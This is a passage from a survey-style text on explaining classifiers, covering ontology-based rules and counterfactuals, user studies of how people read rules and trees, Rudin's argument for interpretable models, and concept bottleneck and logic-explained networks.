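Rafael Penaloza raised a more basic objection in March 2022, when he reviewed an early version of the later paper, *Searching for explanations of black-box classifiers in the space of queries*, for the journal *Semantic Web*. A doctor may describe a cough as dry, but the classifier receives only a sound recording. It might rely on the length of the recording, or on how often or how strongly the patient coughs. An explanation in terms of dry coughs would then mislead readers about what the classifier used.

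Penaloza also noted that new recordings come without annotations, since a hospital that had a doctor describe every cough would have little need for the classifier. This is less of a problem when explaining the classifier's general behaviour, but explaining a patient's own result would first require someone to describe her cough in the right terms. Penaloza was also concerned about the exceptions, because they are often the cases that most need explaining and could include evidence of bias.

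The revised paper did not resolve the main objection. The anonymous reviewer from April 2023 wrote that the method lets experts "rationalize" the classifier's decisions without showing how the classifier reached them.

In the published version, Liartis and colleagues largely accept this. They acknowledge that Rudin's term "summary of predictions" fits approaches like theirs, and say they use "explanation" for consistency with the literature. But they think it reasonable to assume "at least some correlation" between a rule's terms and what the classifier uses, if the rule is short and precise and the explanation dataset accounts for possible biases.

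That claim is modest, and a correlation would exist even in the cases that worry Penaloza, such as a dataset in which sore throats always occur with short recordings. The important condition is that the dataset must account for biases, because someone must then think of recording length and find exemplars where it varies independently of the symptoms.

The coloured solids meet this condition because a computer assigned their colours at random. The grey cube rule is therefore much better supported than the surfboard rule, although the same kind of method found both. Ordinary photographs rarely vary this much, so testing the surfboard rule properly would require editing surfboards out of the pictures.

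Another anonymous reviewer, who recommended rejecting the early version, objected that its promise of "intuitive" and "understandable" explanations was untested. The published paper still lists user studies as future work. The reviewer also thought the ontology for the coloured solids was too simple to show what background knowledge can contribute. The published ontology for these pictures adds only that cubes, grey things, large things and so on are all objects, so the success with the grey cube depended a lot on variables and very little on ontological knowledge.

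### Counterfactuals in the terms of an ontology

A rule describes what many inputs with the same label have in common. Someone who disagrees with a single decision may prefer to know what would have changed it, as the Court of Justice suggested for credit scores. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that leads to a different label.

The smallest pixel change that alters a classifier's label for a photograph is often useless as an explanation. It may produce an adversarial example, a picture that looks identical to the original but gets another label because of tiny changes in brightness. In *Choose Your Data Wisely*, Dervakos, Thomas and colleagues (2023) therefore adopt the idea of measuring the size of a change by its meaning. Their counterfactuals are edits to an input's description in a knowledge graph, such as replacing one object with another. *Structure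 Your Data* (2024), which extends the approach, cites a proof by Browne and Swift that semantics is what separates counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples.

The program doesn't have to draw a new picture. It can search the explanation dataset for an image with a different label and a description that is as close as possible to the original. To compare edits, one can count steps in the ontology's hierarchy. Suppose that:

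- wolves are wild animals, dogs are pets, and both wild animals and pets are animals;
- fences and sofas are artifacts, and trees are plants;
- animals, artifacts and plants are things.

Replacing a wolf with a dog then takes four steps, two up to "animal" and two down to "dog". Replacing a fence with a sofa takes two. Removing an object takes as many steps as there are from it up to "thing", which is two for a fence or a tree.

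Now take a photograph of a wolf, a fence and a tree that the classifier labels "zoo". The explanation dataset contains three other photographs.

| Photograph | Label | Edits to the original description | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, fence, tree | zoo | replace the wolf with a dog | 4 |
| Wolf, tree | not zoo | remove the fence | 2 |
| Dog, sofa | not zoo | replace the wolf with a dog and the fence with a sofa, remove the tree | 8 |

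The first photograph has the same label as the original, so it can't serve as a counterfactual. The smallest change that changes the label is removing the fence. For this classifier, that is a better explanation than the rule about wild animals, and a person can understand it without reading logic.

However, it has the same weakness as the rules. The photograph without a fence is a different photograph, so it may also be darker or show the wolf from further away. If nobody annotated the light, the explanation will attribute the different classification entirely to the fence. *Structure Your Data* notes that *Choose your Data Wisely* urges users to select their data carefully.

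A plain list of objects also leaves out how they relate, so a man riding a horse and a man leading one would have the same list. *Structure Your Data* describes each image as a graph and edits both the objects and the relations between them. Dimitriou, Chaidos and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Edits for Counterfactual Explanations*, compare ways to find such edits, because matching two graphs takes much more computation than matching two lists.

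Unlike the work on rules, *Choose your Data Wisely* includes a user study. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) tests a related method in a different way. This method needs no ontology to find its counterfactuals. It replaces regions of one photograph with regions of another that show the same part, such as a bird's head. The researchers used these counterfactuals to teach people to tell similar kinds of birds apart. This kind of test is closer to Michie's ultra-strong criterion than asking people to rate explanations, because it measures whether they can do something better afterwards.

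## How well people read rules, trees and logical statements

Craven and Shavlik counted nodes and conditions because they found comprehensibility hard to measure, and many later papers used the same measures. These counts are evidence of comprehensibility only if people do better with shorter explanations. Since 2011, researchers have tested this by giving people a model to use and recording their mistakes, speed and opinions. Length made some difference, but so did how the model's conditions were arranged and whether it included new terms that readers had to learn.

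### Tables, trees and ordered lists

The same model can take several forms. Suppose a bank's decisions follow this ordered list:

1. If debt is high, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if income is high, approve.
3. Otherwise, if there is a guarantor, approve.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

A decision table gives the same decision for every applicant:

| Debt | Income | Guarantor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | any | any | refuse |
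| low | high | any | approve |
| low | low | yes | approve |
| low | low | no | refuse |

The table shows more directly than the list which applicants need a guarantor, even though it has nine conditions and the list has three. Only the last two rows of the table depend on a guarantor, and both are for people with low debt and low income. In the list, line 3 mentions neither debt nor income, so the reader has to work out which applicants "otherwise" covers.

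Huysmans and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, asked people to solve problems with tables, binary trees, if-then rules and "oblique" rules, whose conditions combine several features in a weighted sum. People answered more accurately, quickly and confidently with tables, and voted them the easiest to use. They generally made more mistakes and answered more slowly with larger models, although this relationship was weaker in parts of the study. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, add that the study doesn't report whether the participants knew the subject matter, so unfamiliar terms could account for some of the difficulty. But a table with ten yes-or-no conditions can need 1,024 rows, so tables are mainly an option for small models.

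Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, tested the problem with "otherwise" directly. They extracted a tree with 31 nodes from a random forest that predicted which patients had a high risk of diabetes, using newly generated inputs much as Trepan does. They compared this tree with a shorter ordered list made by another program. Forty-six graduate students with a background in machine learning answered five questions about each. The students did better with the tree overall, even though it was much larger. One question about the list required them to recognise that only its first three lines mattered for patients taking arthritis medication. Only 65 per cent got this right, compared with 91 per cent for the corresponding question about the tree.

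These students all knew how to program, so bank customers or patients would probably find an ordered list at least as hard. The diabetes comparison involved only one tree and one list, and the researchers had to adapt the questions to each. A second comparison, on balancing a pole on a moving cart, found no statistically significant difference between a tree and an unordered set of rules.

In a survey for *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017), 66 undergraduates used several rule-based models to make predictions by hand. They were least accurate with an ordered list and most accurate with two kinds of unordered rule set. In an unordered set, a reader can use one rule without first checking that the ones above it don't apply. But the models also differed in size and content, so order may not explain the whole result.

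Bastani and colleagues also checked whether a correct reading of the explanation gives a correct answer about the classifier, which the Trepan Reloaded study did not do. They calculated the random forest's answers to four of the diabetes questions. The tree's answers matched all four and the list's matched three. Four questions are too few to compare the two formats, but other studies could easily add this check.

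### What slows readers down

To find out which properties of a rule set matter, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, wrote rules by hand and varied them one or two properties at a time. The rules described which foods or medicines suited various aliens, so nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Participants had to do one of three things:

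- choose a food or medicine that the rules allow;
- check whether a given recommendation fits the rules;
- say whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether the recommendation fits.

The researchers recruited 900 people through Mechanical Turk but kept only 367, mainly because the rest failed the practice questions. They think many of those people were rushing to get paid. Some may have been unable to follow the rules, and the results don't cover them.

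The table gives the estimated effect of each change on the time people took to reach a correct answer.

| Change to the rules | Medicines | Foods |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 s | +1.0 s |
| One more term in each line's output | +2.4 s | +1.6 s |
| One more new concept | +6.0 s | +5.9 s |
| Defining concepts separately by name, instead of writing them out in the rules | +13.0 s | +7.9 s |
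| One more repetition of the input conditions | +1.9 s | +0.9 s |

New concepts had a clear effect in both versions, and repetition had no clear effect in either. According to the paper's text, the clear effect of rule length was in the food version, but the p-values suggest it was in the medicine version.

None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so they probably spent longer on difficult rules instead of making more mistakes. The type of question mattered more. In the experiment on length, questions about changing a fact took 14 to 21 seconds longer than questions about choosing a recommendation, and people got more of them wrong. Finding a change that would alter the outcome was also the hardest task in the Trepan Reloaded study. Yet refused applicants most need to do this, and the Court of Justice suggested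 explaining credit decisions in a similar way.

The researchers had expected named concepts to help readers, but they made the rules harder to use. The study compared two ways of writing a rule. In an invented example, the first version is that an alien who is "grumpy, or nodding and sunny" should get vegetables. The second version defines such an alien as "restless" on a separate line and uses that word in the rule. This makes the rule shorter, but the reader has to find the definition, check it and return to the rule.

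Ontologies shorten explanations in a similar way. A doctor who already knows a term such as "lung finding" probably saves time, but a patient has to look it up. The experiment may overstate how much ontologies slow readers down, because each named concept appeared only twice in the rules, which left little chance to benefit from learning it. The new concepts were also all unfamiliar because the experiment was about aliens, whereas a familiar concept such as "fruit" would presumably not slow a reader down.

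### When people prefer longer rules

An "understandable" model can be one that people read quickly and accurately, or one that they find believable. Fürnkranz and colleagues call a model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. For example, a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones is easy to apply but implausible.

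They ran five online experiments with 390 people in total, who gave nearly 3,000 judgments. For the main comparison, people saw pairs of computer-generated rules, usually one short and one long, and chose the more plausible. The two rules in a pair covered about the same number of cases. One pair concerned edible mushrooms:

- If the odour is anise, the mushroom is edible.
- If the gills are broad, the stalk is smooth above the ring, there is one ring and the spore print is brown, the mushroom is edible.

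The researchers measured the link between length and preference with Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means people tended to prefer the longer rule.

| Subject of the rules | Pairs of rules | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 10 | 0.37 |
| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 0.20 |
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 0.05 |
| Film ratings | 32 | −0.01 |

The first two values are statistically significant and the others are not. People therefore did not prefer short rules on any of the four subjects. But the strongest result comes from only ten pairs of rules, on which 84 people made 250 judgments in total. If a few of the short mushroom rules sounded odd, that alone could produce much of the correlation.

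Earlier studies had also found that people sometimes want more detail. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe one from 1993 in which medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short. In a 2011 study, 100 students found larger models easier to understand when the subject was labour contracts, which the researchers expected them to know something about, but preferred smaller models when the subject was contact lenses.

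Fürnkranz and colleagues suggest several biases that could make people accept a rule for poor reasons. The best known is the conjunction fallacy. In an experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active woman called Linda, and 85 per cent of people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That cannot be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

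The comparison with rules is not exact, however. Suppose 600 of 1,000 mushrooms with brown spores are edible, and 95 of the 100 that also smell of anise are edible. A rule that predicts a mushroom is edible from its brown spores alone is right 60 per cent of the time, and adding the anise smell as a condition raises that to 95 per cent. Adding a condition can never increase the number of mushrooms a rule covers, but it can make the rule more reliable, so someone who prefers a longer rule without seeing any figures isn't necessarily making a mistake.

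There is better evidence that people pay too little attention to sample size. In one experiment, participants saw how many films each rule covered and how often it was right. One pair looked like this:

- English-language films are bad: right for 518 of 995 films, or 52 per cent.
- English-language films released in 2010 are bad: right for 29 of 55 films, or 53 per cent.

The margin of error is about 3 percentage points for the first rule and 13 for the second, so the one-point difference between them is too small to be meaningful. Across all the pairs, people who saw these figures preferred rules with a higher percentage (τ = 0.24), but the number of films had no clear influence. This matters for rules from knowledge graphs, because many have no exceptions but cover only a few photographs. Readers who see "100 per cent correct" may not consider how many cases the rule covers.

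A single convincing condition can also make a whole rule seem plausible. Other participants rated the relevance of each condition or feature, and for rules about cities, films and mushrooms, the highest rating within a rule predicted which rule people found plausible. A long rule is more likely to include something that sounds relevant, whether or not the classifier needs it. The algorithm of Dervakos and colleagues favours long rules, so its rules could be more persuasive without being more accurate.

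The remaining proposals are more tentative. People may favour rules that mention things they recognise, but Fürnkranz and colleagues found no clear effect when they estimated recognition from links between Wikipedia articles. People may also lose confidence when a rule includes weak evidence. In a forensic science experiment, weak evidence of guilt made participants less likely to believe that the accused was guilty. People also seem to trust rules whose conditions belong together. They were more willing to accept that a European capital of culture is a good place to live if it has many book publishers than if many airlines were founded there.

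### Misreading "and" and "only"

Some people may have preferred longer rules because they misread the word "and". If a host invites "friends and colleagues", a guest only has to be one or the other. Someone who reads "and" this way in a rule will think each extra condition makes the rule cover more cases, when it makes the rule cover fewer.

To test whether people preferred longer rules because they misread "and", Fürnkranz and colleagues added questions to the entry quiz for a new group. Each question paired a rule whose conditions could never hold together with another rule, which people had to recognise as more plausible. The share who failed the quiz rose from 11 to 31 per cent for cities and from 13 to 44 per cent for mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (τ = −0.03) but remained for mushrooms (τ = 0.28). Misreading "and" could therefore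 explain the result for cities but not for mushrooms. The failure rates only roughly indicate how many people misread the word, because some who failed may have understood it but not noticed that the conditions conflicted.

The symbol ∀, usually worded as "only", is probably harder. *OWL Pizzas* (Rector, Drummond and colleagues, 2004) describes common mistakes from more than a dozen courses on OWL and its predecessors. One was to assume that "only" implies "some". In OWL, a pizza with no toppings counts as having only vegetable toppings, just as a blank photograph satisfies ∀depicts.WildAnimal. These are teachers' observations, so they show that the mistake occurs but not how often.

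The mistake doesn't affect every explanation that uses ∀. "Everything it contains is something other than a floor" is clumsy, but it can be shortened to "it contains no floor", which is also true of a blank photograph. The mistake arises with positive statements such as "it depicts only wild animals". A program that turns class expressions into English could avoid it by writing "it depicts nothing except wild animals, and possibly nothing at all".

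### Convincing people and helping them predict

Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022) found in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* that people can prefer one explanation but do better with another. The explanations described how a simulated car chooses its next action on a motorway. The system learned by trial and error rather than from labelled examples, but it resembles a classifier because it assigns an action to each situation.

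The 231 participants first watched short clips of the car and predicted its next actions. They then made four more predictions with an explanation in one of four formats: a decision tree, a written description, a simplified description with indentation, or a computer program made of if-else statements. People with the tree got an estimated 1.3 more of the four predictions right than people with the simplified description, and 1.1 more than people with the ordinary description. But people rated the simplified description more useful than the tree or the program.

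The result was different for people who reported little experience with computers, who predicted better with the simplified text than with the tree or the program. One participant who received the program called it "functionally useless". The size of this difference is uncertain, because each format had only about 58 readers and only some of them had little computing experience. Still, the difference is a good reason not to assume that a format that works for graduate students will also work for the public.

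The researchers also showed each person one of two videos at the start. The same policy controlled the car in both, but the car reached the finish line in one and crashed in the other. People who saw it finish had a more favourable attitude towards the system afterwards, but they did not predict its actions any better. Their attitude therefore depended partly on the video, which had nothing to do with the explanation.

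Several of the studies described earlier measured only preferences. For example, participants compared ECII's word lists with those from GPT-4 or from people, but never had to use a list to predict anything. In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) also focused on what people want. They selected twelve forms of explanation, including rules and decision trees, that they judged a person could follow without technical knowledge. They then interviewed 32 laypeople, who chose and sorted cards showing these forms for tasks in health, safety, finance and education.

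Such interviews can show what people need an explanation for. In an example from Jin and colleagues, an AI system estimates house prices. A seller may want to know how to raise the price of a house, while an estate agent may want to know why the estimate differs from their own, so the two might need different explanations of the same prediction. But sorting cards doesn't test whether people read a tree correctly, and the results for the simulated car cast some doubt on the assumption that trees require no technical background.

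Choosing explanations for their plausibility can also hide what a classifier does. The tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted had a strange branch for patients over 50 with high cholesterol. It labelled them low risk for diabetes if they had any of several other diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, and high risk if they had none. A physician knew of no link between these diagnoses and diabetes, but suggested that patients who had them were more likely to have seen a doctor in the past year. The doctor may then have helped them reduce their risk.

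The data supported this idea, since patients with no previous visits had a higher risk than similar patients with one. The random forest followed the same pattern, and anyone who used it to decide who needed preventive care might have withdrawn that care from people who were benefiting. If the researchers had kept only rules that sounded sensible, they would probably have discarded the one that revealed the problem.

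### Learning from a machine's rules

Under Michie's ultra-strong criterion, people who see what a machine has learned must perform better than people who study only the data. Muggleton and colleagues tested this in 2018 with logic programs, which are sets of Horn rules that a computer can run.

One issue was whether it helps to give intermediate ideas their own names. A program that knows only "father" and "mother" needs four rules to define a grandparent, one for each combination, and eight to define a great-grandparent. Adding the relation "parent" makes this much shorter:

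father(x, y) → parent(x, y)
mother(x, y) → parent(x, y)
parent(x, y), parent(y, z) → grandparent(x, z)

Defining a great-grandparent then takes only one more rule. Fürnkranz and colleagues argue that this kind of structure should make rules much easier to understand, but they found little evidence for it. They cite a small study by Schmid and colleagues (2017) in which people answered questions about a family tree using such definitions. The results partly supported the idea that structure helps when it shortens a program. But people did not answer consistently faster when the relations had meaningful names, and encouraging them to think of names themselves did not help either. Together with the experiment on aliens, this suggests that a new term is worth introducing only if it saves the reader a good deal of work.

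Muggleton and colleagues tested Michie's ultra-strong criterion with a definition that a program called Metagol had learned from examples. Participants could not work out the relation from the examples on their own, but they could apply it correctly once they had seen the definition. This meets the criterion for at least one relation that is hard to discover and easy to use. The definition was short, and participants had no competing method of their own.

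Explanations can also make people worse at a task. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2021), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, taught people simple two-player games with the help of rules that a machine had learned. They proposed that such rules help only if they are simple enough for a person to learn and take less mental work to use than the person's alternative method. Compared with people who learned alone, participants played significantly better when given rules that met both conditions and significantly worse when given rules that did not.

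Researchers would have missed this harm without a group that received no explanation, because the better of two kinds of explanation may still be worse than none. The comparison of Trepan with Trepan Reloaded had no such group because participants needed a tree to answer the questions.

### Fitting an ontology to its reader

An ontology is a set of logical statements, so people can misread it too. Confalonieri and Guizzardi argue that using an ontology, a knowledge graph or a decision tree to explain a classifier does not make the result self-explanatory.

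They propose two remedies. The first is "ontological unpacking", which identifies what in the world would make a statement in the ontology true. This adds detail, so they want to combine it with methods for removing whatever a particular reader doesn't need. The second is to use the ontology's hierarchy to adjust the level of detail, replacing a term with a more general one for a layperson or a more specific one for an expert. This can be done without retraining the classifier.

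Their example is a system that predicts heart attacks. A doctor reads that the patient has asymptomatic chest pain and an upsloping peak segment, a feature of the heart's electrical trace, and that the probability of a heart attack is 89 per cent. The patient reads that the cause is high blood pressure and that the risk is "high". The patient's version is easier to read, and it uses a term most people know, which should avoid the added difficulty that Lage and colleagues measured for new concepts.

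But the example also shows that simplifying an explanation can make it false. The small ontology defines high blood pressure as the combination of those two findings, which is not what the term means in medicine. A patient might therefore try to lower their blood pressure, although the prediction may not have depended on it. The ontology also labels any probability up to 50 per cent as "low", so a patient with a 45 per cent chance of a heart attack would read that the risk is low.

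Confalonieri and Guizzardi offer this as an illustration and did not test it on patients or doctors. A proper test would ask both groups to predict the classifier's output for other patients, and would check those predictions against its actual output. If the simpler wording led patients to wrong predictions, it would have failed as an explanation even if they preferred it.

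## Classifiers that decide through named concepts, 2018 to 2026

An explanation can misdescribe a classifier. One remedy is to build a classifier that decides in terms people can read, so that it needs no separate explanation. For a table of criminal records, a short list of rules may be enough. For a photograph, a network must first turn the pixels into named concepts, and what the network learns to detect may differ from what those names are meant to describe.

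### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should use interpretable classifiers instead of explaining opaque ones. Rudin's reasons are that explanations can be unfaithful and that opaque classifiers are usually no more accurate, at least for tables with meaningful columns. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed data set. Reading the models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting those improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

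Rudin also compares COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, with a list of three rules and a default. A program called CORELS learned the list from Florida data:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
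4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list and COMPAS had similar rates of true and false positives. The list predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 19-year-old woman with no record, and a defendant can see this and object to it. Clerical errors are also less likely with a short list. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of answers, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one mistake.

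CORELS looks for the list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list of rules is a hard search problem, but CORELS solved it for the Florida data in under a minute.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why simple models often do well. When outcomes are noisy, many models predict about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple, as long as simple models can approximate complex ones. The argument does not apply to problems without noise, such as recognizing whether a photograph contains a chair, and Rudin accepts that enormously complex networks dominate computer vision and language.

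In 2018, Rudin suggested banning opaque classifiers from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. Under a weaker proposal, organisations would have to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives.

### Replies to Rudin

Rudin writes that explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the classifier everywhere could replace it. This is a good argument against surrogates of the whole classifier, such as extracted trees. But an abductive explanation can be exactly right about the inputs it covers without modelling the others.

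Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply that an explanation can be useful even if it is only approximate. Doctors' own explanations often don't match the process that led them to a judgement, and people rely on them anyway. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when the classifier came with saliency maps. The maps made them more likely to follow the classifier when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. The study doesn't show that an interpretable classifier would have helped them less.

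Another reply concerns accuracy. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) compared the AUC of four kinds of opaque model with that of simpler models on 13 tabular data sets. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one.

| Model | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Opaque models | 0.917 |
| Additive model, one curve per feature | 0.900 |
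| Predictor rebuilt from SHAP scores | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |

Selbæk and Hammer think these results tend to count against Rudin, since the additive model is less accurate and the SHAP scores preserve most of the information in the opaque models. They add that this doesn't settle the debate, which also concerns whether people can audit and contest decisions. The third row could also support Rudin, because if a predictor built from the explanations is almost as accurate as the opaque model, a bank could use it instead. The rebuilt predictor also accounts for only about 80 per cent of the variation in the opaque models' scores, so someone who relies on it to understand a particular decision could be misled.

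*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people understand "interpretable" models better than opaque ones. Participants saw data about a student or a house, predicted a model's output and named the feature that mattered most. There was no statistically significant difference in how well they understood the two interpretable models and the two opaque ones. People who saw a decision tree often named the feature at its root, whether or not it was the most important. The study did not test whether people could find a mistake in a model or challenge its decision, which matter more to Rudin's argument than predicting outputs. The accuracy results partly support Rudin, because the opaque models did better only on a measure tied to the task, such as precision among the top 25 per cent of cases.

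### Concept bottlenecks

None of these models can start from pixels and still be readable. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, therefore divide an image classifier into two steps. A network g first predicts a fixed list of concepts from the image, and a second model f predicts the label from those concepts alone:

label = f(g(x))

For knee X-rays, the concepts are ten signs that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space, and the label is the severity of arthritis. Only the training images need annotations, which must cover every concept.

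Suppose the second step is a weighted sum, and the classifier labels a knee "severe" if the total is at least 2.

| Concept | Network's score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed joint space | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| Bone spur | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Calcification | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Total | | | 2.20 |

The knee gets the label "severe". A radiologist sees on the X-ray that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image, so she changes the spur's score from 0.8 to 0. The total falls to 1.40, and the label changes to "not severe". She can also find out what the classifier would have decided without the narrowing (0.85, so "not severe"). The answer is exact because the second step makes the classifier's decision. She still can't tell from the scores why the network detected a spur.

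Koh and colleagues compared this design with ordinary networks on the X-rays and on photographs of 200 bird species, which they described with 112 attributes such as wing colour. They trained the two steps in three ways: independently, using the true concepts to train the second step; in sequence, using the network's predicted concepts instead; and jointly.

| Training | Error in arthritis grade (0 to 3) | Bird species misidentified |
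|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Predicting through the concepts did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, where radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade, but it lowered accuracy on the birds by 2 to 7 percentage points. The researchers also tried to recover the concepts from the ordinary networks' hidden layers, much as others label hidden neurons. They got about 9 per cent of the bird attributes wrong this way, compared with 3 per cent for the bottleneck models.

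Replacing just two predicted concepts with the true ones reduced the error on the X-rays from over 0.4 to about 0.3. A program made these corrections using the annotations, so a busy radiologist might do worse. When the researchers pasted each bird species onto one kind of background for training and a different kind for testing, the bottleneck models misidentified 48 to 50 per cent of the birds, compared with 63 per cent for the ordinary network.

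A user can also edit the image so that a concept appears or disappears. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) distinguishes this from correcting the predicted concept. Editing the image tests both how the classifier detects concepts and how it uses them to choose a class, while correcting a concept tests only how it chooses the class.

More recent designs relax the requirement for a fixed list of concepts. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), the bottleneck is a written caption, and a text classifier uses it to choose the label. For the 20 most frequently misclassified labels in each data set, adding one concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points, for example from 60.6 to 72.8 per cent on flower photographs. But the added concept was always the top-ranked one for the correct label, so it partly revealed the answer. The gain shows that the text classifier responds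 to such concepts, but it doesn't show that a person who didn't know the flower could have supplied the right one.

### Reading a formula off the second step

If the second step is a neural network, its weights are as hard to read as those of any other neural network. A logic-explained network is a neural network from which a program can extract a logical formula. *Logic Explained Networks* (2021) describes the general design, in which both the inputs and the outputs are concepts with values between 0 and 1. Such a network can be the classifier or imitate an opaque one, as surrogate trees do.

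In the version by Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, training encourages the network to use few concepts for each label. Let γⱼ be the sum of the absolute weights that leave concept j. The relative importance of the concept is

importance(j) = exp((γⱼ − γ_max) ÷ τ)

where γ_max is the largest such sum and τ is a setting. The network multiplies each concept by its importance before using it. Training also penalises the network for spreading importance over many concepts.

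Suppose a classifier of photographs has γ = 4 for "fence", 3.5 for "wild animal" and 1 for "tree". With τ = 1, the importances are 1, 0.61 and 0.05. The program keeps concepts with an importance of at least 0.5, so it leaves "tree" out of the explanation. For each photograph, it then rounds the values of the other two concepts to yes or no and records the network's label.

| Fence | Wild animal | Label |
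|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | zoo |
| yes | no | zoo |
| no | yes | not zoo |
| no | no | not zoo |

Each row with the label "zoo" becomes one part of the formula:

(fence ∧ wild animal) ∨ (fence ∧ ¬wild animal)

This simplifies to "fence". The formula exposes a classifier that ignores animals.

*Logic Explained Networks* claims that when the network is the classifier, the formulas match its predictions perfectly. That holds only if rounding the scores and leaving out weak concepts don't change any predictions. Two photographs with "fence" scores of 0.55 and 0.95 both count as having a fence, but the network may label only the second "zoo". "Tree" is missing from the formula, although it has a small influence and could decide a close case. To keep formulas short, Barbiero and colleagues also stop adding rows once this no longer improves accuracy on a separate set of examples. The formula is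 therefore a summary of the second step, and its fidelity needs to be measured.

They report that their networks matched opaque models in four case studies and were more accurate than existing interpretable ones. *LogicCBMs* (2025) builds learnable logical operations directly into the classifier, so that these operations help produce the prediction.

### Adding up ontology classes

Long formulas are a poor way to express a decision that depends on many small considerations, so people often use points instead. *Towards Knowledge-driven Distillation and Explanation of Black-box Models* (Confalonieri, Galliani and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a Florida score sheet for felonies. Possession of cocaine counts for 16 points if it is the main offence, a moderate injury to a victim for 18, and failing to appear in court for 4. Prison is compulsory above 44 points.

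Perceptron connectives add such scores to description logic. The expression

∇ᵗ(C₁ : w₁, …, Cₙ : wₙ)

describes every individual for whom the weights of the ontology classes it belongs to add up to at least t. (For Florida, t has to be slightly above 44, since a total of exactly 44 is not enough.) The m-of-n tests in Trepan are the special case in which every weight is 1 and the threshold is m.

Suppose a clinic wants to identify urgent patients:

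Urgent ≡ ∇⁵(∃has.LungFinding : 3, ∃has.SoreThroat : 2, Over65 : 2, Vaccinated : −1)

The symbol ≡ means that the two sides cover the same individuals. Ana is 70, and her record lists a dry cough, a sore throat and a vaccination. The ontology defines a dry cough as a kind of "lung finding", so she has one even though nobody recorded it. Her total is 3 + 2 + 2 − 1 = 6, so she is classified as urgent.

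The weights can come from a linear classifier, such as logistic regression, trained in the usual way on inputs that record which classes a patient belongs to. If the classifier's constant is −5, it applies the same test as a threshold of 5, so one can copy its weights into the ontology.

Once the score is part of the ontology, a reasoner can combine it with the other statements there. It can infer that every patient over 65 with a lung finding and a sore throat is urgent, whether vaccinated or not. If the ontology also states that urgent patients need a same-day appointment, the reasoner can infer that Ana needs one.

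Negative weights, though, can make the reasoner and the original linear classifier disagree. Ben is also 70 and has a dry cough, and his record mentions neither a sore throat nor a vaccination. His recorded total is 5, so the classifier would label him urgent. But an ontology allows for facts that nobody recorded, and if Ben has had the vaccine, his total is only 4. The reasoner therefore can't conclude that he is urgent. To make the two agree, someone has to record that he is not vaccinated.

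The new connective makes some definitions much shorter. If a description logic already has "and", "or" and "not", adding the connective doesn't let it express anything more or make reasoning harder in general. Confalonieri and colleagues expect people to see how one change would affect the outcome more easily from scores than from a large tree, but they had not yet run the user study they planned to test this. In the earlier experiment by Huysmans and colleagues, people did better with decision tables than with rules based on weighted sums.

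### Comparing a network with expert knowledge

A bottleneck model can use sensible concepts in ways that no expert would accept. X-NeSyL, which Natalia Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues published in 2021, checks for this with an expert knowledge graph. Their classifier detects architectural elements in photographs of monuments, then uses them to predict the style. The graph links each element to the styles in which it occurs.

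The method uses SHAP to measure how much each element contributes to each style, and draws the large contributions as links in a second graph. Suppose the experts link horseshoe arches and lobed arches to the Hispanic-Muslim style. If the network relies on horseshoe arches and pointed arches, its graph has an extra link for pointed arches and lacks the one for lobed arches, so the distance between the graphs is 2. During training, the method also penalises contributions that contradict the experts.

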